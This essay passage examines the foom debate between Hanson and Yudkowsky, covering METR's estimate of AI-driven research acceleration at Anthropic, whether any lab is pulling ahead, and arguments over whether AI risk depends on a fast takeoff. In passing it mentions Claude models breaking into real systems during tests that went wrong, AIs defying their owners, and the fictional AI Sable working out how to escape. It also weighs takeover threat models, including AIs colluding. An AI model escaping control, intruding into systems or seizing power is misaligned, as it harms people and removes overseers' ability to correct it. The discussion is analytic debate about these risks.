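Some algorithmic improvements also mainly help large projects. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. He concludes that this effect would probably only slightly slow a software-only explosion, given how AI companies seem to measure their progress. It is a bigger problem for a team in a basement, which couldn't use the technique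 or even discover that it works.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

There is now some direct evidence of recursivity, the factor Yudkowsky cared most about. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup.

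Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what METR's staff found during eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed researchers and studied internal data. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

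The 80 percent is less certain than the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computers for their experiments. He used a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Doubling the labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both labour and computing makes it twice as fast. Once Tadepalli counted the extra computing, AI's share of the acceleration fell below half. By this formula, a small project with brilliant AI researchers and few computers would be at a serious disadvantage. But the formula doesn't rule out foom, because a thousandfold increase in research labour on fixed hardware would still make progress about 45 times as fast, if the formula held that far.

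The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong. He observed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a new speed-up on top of the old one, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. So Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. In that case the acceleration came from a technique spreading between rivals, as Hanson would expect, and has little to do with recursion.

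METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist couldn't, so its judgement deserves more weight, but outsiders can't check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks in sight, but the analysis of bottlenecks was also among the material Anthropic redacted.

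A doubled pace fits a year's progress into six months, which is far short of foom. It is still a larger speed-up than many people who follow AI closely had expected.

### Whether anyone is pulling away

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its estimate is evidence about speed. Locality, or whether one project pulls ahead of the rest, also depends on how much its rivals sped up. If one company doubles its pace while its rivals keep to the old one, each year it gains on them by a year's worth of progress at the old pace, but it gains nothing if they all double.

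Anthropic's rivals seem to be speeding up too. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that in early 2026, AI tools were making research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Late in the year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the state of the art, and the best models that anyone can download are some months behind. Which company leads has also changed. This is much closer to what Hanson described than to one system outgrowing the rest of the world.

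Some evidence supports the opposite view. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Companies can spend revenue on computing power, so past success helps them succeed again. Their size doesn't rule out foom either, though $100 billion in revenue is only about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. A company that large still depends on the rest of the economy for chips and electricity, which Hanson would count among the limits on a leader.

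Public models may be a poor guide to the real gaps, because the leading companies keep stronger ones for their own use. These companies are also becoming more secretive. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. Yudkowsky had expected improvements to stay local because they wouldn't work in other systems, but Anthropic evidently hides its improvements because it thinks they would work well there. So Hanson was right that improvements can spread, but whether they do now depends on how well a few companies keep them secret.

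Faster research also makes a secret worth more. Suppose rivals always need six months to find out what the leader has done and copy it. If research runs at twice the old pace, the leader is ahead by what used to be a year of progress. At twenty times the old pace, it is ahead by what used to be ten years, even though its secrets leak as fast as ever. For Hanson to be right about locality in that world, copying would have to speed up along with research. It might, since the rivals would have AI researchers too, but the gaps between companies in 2026 are weak evidence about whether it would.

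## Does the case for AI risk work depend on foom?

In a 2017 blog post, Hanson argued that if no single project will outgrow the rest of the world, society has much less reason to work on AI risk now. He thought only two things could make that work a priority, foom or an ambition to keep all later generations, human or artificial, under the tight control of people alive today. He considered such control very hard to achieve and not obviously worth pursuing. He also complained that AI risk had become a busy field in which almost nobody still assessed how likely foom was.

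Hanson meant this as a claim about society as a whole, and about the present. He agreed that people who build AIs should think about how to keep control of them, just as founders should with their companies. In a later discussion on LessWrong, he said he was calling foom the best argument for urgency and wasn't guessing at anyone's motives.

### The comparison with organisations

Hanson was relaxed mainly because people already live with things more powerful than themselves. Most firms, cities and nations are stronger than any individual and, in his view, smarter too, but they mostly stay under control and none has destroyed the world. People control them through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving their every action or knowing their motives in detail. If a company harms people, they can sue it, stop dealing with it, shame it or vote for politicians who will restrain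 it. Hanson asked why these methods should stop working once organisations have AI inside them.

Hanson gave examples in a June 2022 post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* If an AI that schedules a firm's taxis stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a company or an army might defy its investors or its government, and could do a lot of damage before they cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals sometimes do this too, and he saw no reason to fear an AI coup in someone else's firm more than a human one. Where bystanders might get hurt, as with cars and planes, he thought liability insurance was enough.

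Insurance works only for harms that leave survivors to compensate and an insurer able to pay. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, objected more broadly in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He granted that large organisations are superintelligent in a way, but expected AIs to be so much smarter that we could learn very little from experience with organisations. Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira kept invoking a single dominant AI, which can exist only after a foom. He argued that the AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control it while it was still growing.

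Hanson's critique is a good answer to the scenario of one runaway system, but it doesn't cover a world in which many AIs overtake people at about the same time. When Hanson and Shapira debated in 2024, Hanson said that small parts of the world can't easily grow much faster than the whole, because they mostly grow by trading with everyone else. Shapira answered that horses used to be part of the human economy and stopped growing with it when people no longer needed them for transport. If people lost their economic value in the same way, competition among AIs might protect the AIs from each other without protecting people.

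### What waiting means once the systems exist

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson agreed that AI would eventually deserve a lot of effort, and objected only to the timing. He argued that people will know more later about how AIs work and how they fit into the economy, and that money saved now will have grown by then. He asked the interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. In his view, it makes sense to build up a research field only shortly before anyone needs it. He also worried that years of early warnings would teach the public to ignore the subject by the time it became urgent.

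Foom would be an exception to Hanson's advice to wait because it would arrive with so little warning. Suppose human-level AI will appear all at once, at a random moment, after an average wait of 200 years. Then the chance of it appearing is half a percent next year and nearly 5 percent within a decade, and anyone who hasn't prepared before it arrives is too late. If progress instead comes in many small steps, and researchers can see that they are only halfway, the chance of finishing in the next few years is tiny. So the advice to wait depends on how large the steps in AI progress are and on how far there is to go.

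It also depends on whether a late burst of effort can replace a long early one. Hanson thought that solving a problem mostly takes total resources and not time. Several LessWrong commenters doubted this. One guessed that the output of a software project is proportional to

time × log(number of programmers).

By that formula, ten people working for 20 years would achieve as much as ten billion people working for two. The formula is only a guess, and another commenter pointed out that separate teams seeking a single breakthrough would do much better than it predicts, since each team adds its own chance of success. But some research has to happen in sequence. The computer engineer Wei Dai added that a shortage of talented people was limiting the field more than a lack of money. Although a funder can save money for later, leaving a researcher idle for ten years doesn't produce more researchers.

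Hanson wanted people to wait to study AI control until they could see in detail how AIs do real tasks where losing control matters. They can see that now, because companies sell AI agents that write software and operate computers, and Claude models have broken into real systems during tests that went wrong. In 2023 Hanson said that chatbots were very unlike the AIs people feared, which were broadly capable agents that improved themselves and hid their intentions. Today's agents are more like that description, though they still need human help to improve themselves. So by Hanson's own reasoning, this is a good time to study how to control AI, even if 2005 was not.

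Some people who work with these systems are alarmed. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to hurt and oppress each other. Hanson has warned against believing researchers who say their own field needs more money. That is a fair reason to discount Hubinger's estimate somewhat, but it applies less to Coxon because he gave up his job.

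Hanson's advice covered policy as well as research. In 2023 he thought it was far too early for strong regulation, but he was happy to support a few cheap policies. These included making developers liable for a foom, insuring people against robots taking most jobs, and requiring companies to train AIs inside secure operating systems.

### Reasons for urgency without foom

In a 2019 reply to Hanson's 2017 post, Wei Dai gave four reasons to work urgently on alignment, the problem of giving AIs the right values, even if the gains from AI are spread across many projects.

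- Property rights may not survive once AIs are much more capable than the people who own things.
- It probably costs extra to build an AI with reliably good values. If the first human-level AIs don't have them, safer AIs may never be able to compete.
- AIs may take over the economy slowly by their standards but quickly by ours. Humans could end up with a very small share of the future even if property rights hold.
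- Very capable AIs may be able to change what people believe and want, and people would need an equally capable AI on their side to protect them.

None of these requires one project to outgrow the rest. Hanson had recognised the first himself. When he polled his Twitter followers on why AI risk might be a priority, he listed the failure of property rights separately from foom. So the choice he offered in 2017, between foom and a wish to control all later generations, was incomplete. Someone who wants AIs not to kill or rob people is asking for much less than control over every future generation.

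Hanson's reply to Wei Dai was mostly about timing. He said that AI with fully general abilities wasn't remotely close, and that until it was, a few people should keep watch and warn everyone else. He thought such a big change could come soon only through an enormous, foom-like lump of innovation. Wei Dai couldn't understand why Hanson had spent years debating foom but didn't think "no foom, but AI fairly soon" was worth mentioning.

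Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, held roughly that view. He didn't think foom was very likely, but he estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss. In an interview that Wei Dai quoted, he gave a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35 percent chance within 20. Hanson called these numbers "crazy extreme" and said he would happily bet against them. Neither period is over, so Hanson could still win such a bet, but progress since then has made Christiano's numbers look much more reasonable than Hanson's estimate of a century or more.

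Christiano's work is also a small test of the advice to wait. In 2017 he and several colleagues published a method for training an AI on people's preferences between two behaviours. Developers later used it to make chatbots follow instructions. The team had tested it on simulated robots and video games, which supports Hanson's preference for working on concrete systems, but they developed it before those chatbots existed.

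Shapira is much closer to the person Hanson had in mind. He said that whether software can quickly surpass human abilities was a "huge crux" for him, and agreed that rapid gains were a key part of his scenario. He saw no reason to be more than 90 percent sure that progress would be slow enough to survive, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of disaster. Hanson put the chance of the foom scenario at "much less than one percent". He complained that Shapira was appealing only to uncertainty and logical possibility. Shapira answered that some possible AI designs are fairly simple but can plan their way to almost any outcome, so reaching the first one need not take long.

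### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published a book arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. Clara Collier objected in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, that this conclusion depends on a fast takeoff, an assumption they barely introduce and never defend. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe, and so can't learn from its mistakes. Collier thought this was true only if superintelligence will be so different from earlier AIs that studying them doesn't help. If progress is continuous, even if it's fairly fast, people can learn from the weaker systems first.

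Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument doesn't need foom. In the fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI can't improve itself very much until after humanity has lost control, and Harms said they wrote it that way on purpose. They also allow for thousands of superhuman AIs instead of one. Harms compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, but if their one attempt fails, everyone dies. Similarly, people would learn something from a weak AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

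In the comments, Collier conceded that she had used the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate. She still thought the book's argument depended on a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with fully general abilities and the systems before it. In the story, the company leaves its AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable works out how to escape. Another commenter answered that Sable is only a smarter version of its predecessors, and that the three technical advances behind it are about as big as the ones between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Collier asked why lessons from earlier models wouldn't then help people contain Sable. She also doubted that any particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success would depend on how people and other AIs responded, and perhaps on slow biological experiments.

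Harms was right that AI could be extremely dangerous without foom. Even the discontinuity Collier described is a gap between one generation of AI and the next, and several companies could cross it together. But Collier was right that the book needs more than this to show that everyone *will* die. If lessons from weaker systems carry over well enough, the single attempt might succeed, and the asteroid comparison doesn't rule that out. The case for urgent work doesn't depend on such certainty, and Collier agreed that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high.

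MIRI's case also doesn't require one project to outgrow the rest of the world. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) list five key points in *The Problem*: AI won't stop at the human level, superintelligent AIs will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be wrong, building such AIs would be lethal, and a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent that outcome. They expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, but that could happen at many companies at once.

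Outside MIRI, there is even less agreement on foom. Collier wrote that the intelligence explosion was probably the most controversial premise among people who take superintelligent AI seriously, and that most safety researchers were much less convinced of it than MIRI was. Hanson had already told AI Impacts in 2019 that more people seemed to be distancing themselves from foom. He said he hadn't heard many other reasons to start work on AI risk early, although Wei Dai had given him several that year.

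### Whether the community stopped listening

Hanson's complaint that people had stopped defending foom is stronger than his claim that everything depended on it. He had a point that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for years the best-known book on AI risk, largely assumed one project could pull far ahead. Collier made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares eleven years later. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson wrote that he had once been part of the conversation, but that no one in it seemed to have engaged with him for years. A field can come to look unanimous without anyone suppressing dissent if, as Hanson suspected, people who find the subject unconvincing go off to do something else and advocates can get far more funding than sceptics.

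Some reactions to that post support him. In a LessWrong thread about it, *Linkpost*, one reader felt little motivation to engage with Hanson because he gave his own argument for safety instead of answering the arguments for risk. In a second thread, someone called the article trash. But the neglect was partly mutual, since Hanson had admitted to reading only a small fraction of what others had written.

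Another LessWrong user, a foom sceptic, complained that the site attracted people who believed in foom, and pointed to downvotes. A believer in fairly fast takeoff apologised and agreed that the site was tilted that way. But LessWrong readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it, and they had voted the sceptic's comments up as worth reading and down on agreement. So the sceptic was outnumbered, but the votes don't suggest that people refused to listen.

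The same believer said the debate had moved on because large general-purpose models and shorter timelines had made Hanson's views less plausible. People were now arguing over whether takeoff would be as fast as Yudkowsky expected or more gradual, as Christiano and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected. Using a public model of takeoff speeds, the believer guessed that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20 percent of AI research to doing all of it, and about six months more to approach the physical limits of intelligence on existing supercomputers. That is much slower than Yudkowsky expected, and the believer thought several competing groups might well reach that point together. People had clearly kept thinking about takeoff, but they had put more work into how fast it would be than into whether one project would control it, the question Hanson cared about most.

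Yudkowsky's own institute published the original debate as a book, so it is also hard to say that the community buried it. Still, Hanania wrote in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that he had been drawn to Yudkowsky's ideas and learned only recently that the two men had been arguing for a decade and a half. Hanson didn't stay isolated for long after his 2022 post. Five months later, the Future of Life Institute interviewed him for a podcast episode, *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which covered when to start worrying about AI safety. In 2023 he invited people to discuss AI risk with him and listed fourteen conversations, including ones with Zvi Mowshowitz, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety work.

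### "Othering" AIs

Hanson had arranged those conversations partly because he found the two sides tended to talk past each other. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), he cited a study in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave 0.38 percent. He had heard a rumour that the study covered four risks, and that AI was the only one where long discussion failed to narrow the gap.

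Hanson's best single explanation was that some people "other" AIs more, thinking of humans as "us" and AIs as "them", much as some people do with foreigners or other races. He observed that people who favour humans also tend to expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at plotting together, and to think that AIs' experiences matter less. He thought it would be puzzling for these opinions to go together unless partiality caused them, though he accepted that seeing differences can also cause partiality. Hanson returned to the subject in a September 2026 post, *Don't Other AIs*.

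In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered that some differences are worth fearing. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, it isn't prejudice to worry about Bob gaining power. Carlsmith also pointed out that Yudkowsky and people like him don't mind that AIs are made of silicon, and are generally happy to care about AIs that can feel. Hanson can call the extra fear of AIs arbitrary only if AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people or create a worthless future. Carlsmith thought Hanson had not argued enough for this. Companies may train AIs to fit into human jobs without giving them human values, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the military and physical power.

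A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended another part of Hanson's view. The commenter argued that smart people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but don't because they don't see themselves as one group. AIs might not band together either, and an AI plotting a takeover would risk exposure every time it told another AI about its plan. The LessWrong commenter who expected a three-year takeoff had drawn the opposite lesson from colonial history, because the colonial powers constantly fought each other but still conquered most of the people they met.

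Carlsmith took Hanson's point about future humans more seriously. Hanson expects people's values to change enormously even without AI, and mostly not because people reason their way to better ones. He asks why anyone should want so much more control over AIs than over their own descendants. Carlsmith shared Hanson's discomfort with trying to control what later generations value. But he noted that if our descendants' values would horrify us even after careful reflection, we have a reason to want more influence over the future.

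Even if Hanson is right about why people fear AI, they could still be right to fear it. The opinions he found puzzling might go together because someone with good reason to expect dangerous AIs will expect them to be dangerous in several ways. Hanson accepts in his own case that explaining why someone holds a view doesn't show the view is wrong. He wrote that being on the autistic spectrum probably makes him less horrified by strange ways of thinking, and that this doesn't obviously make him wrong.
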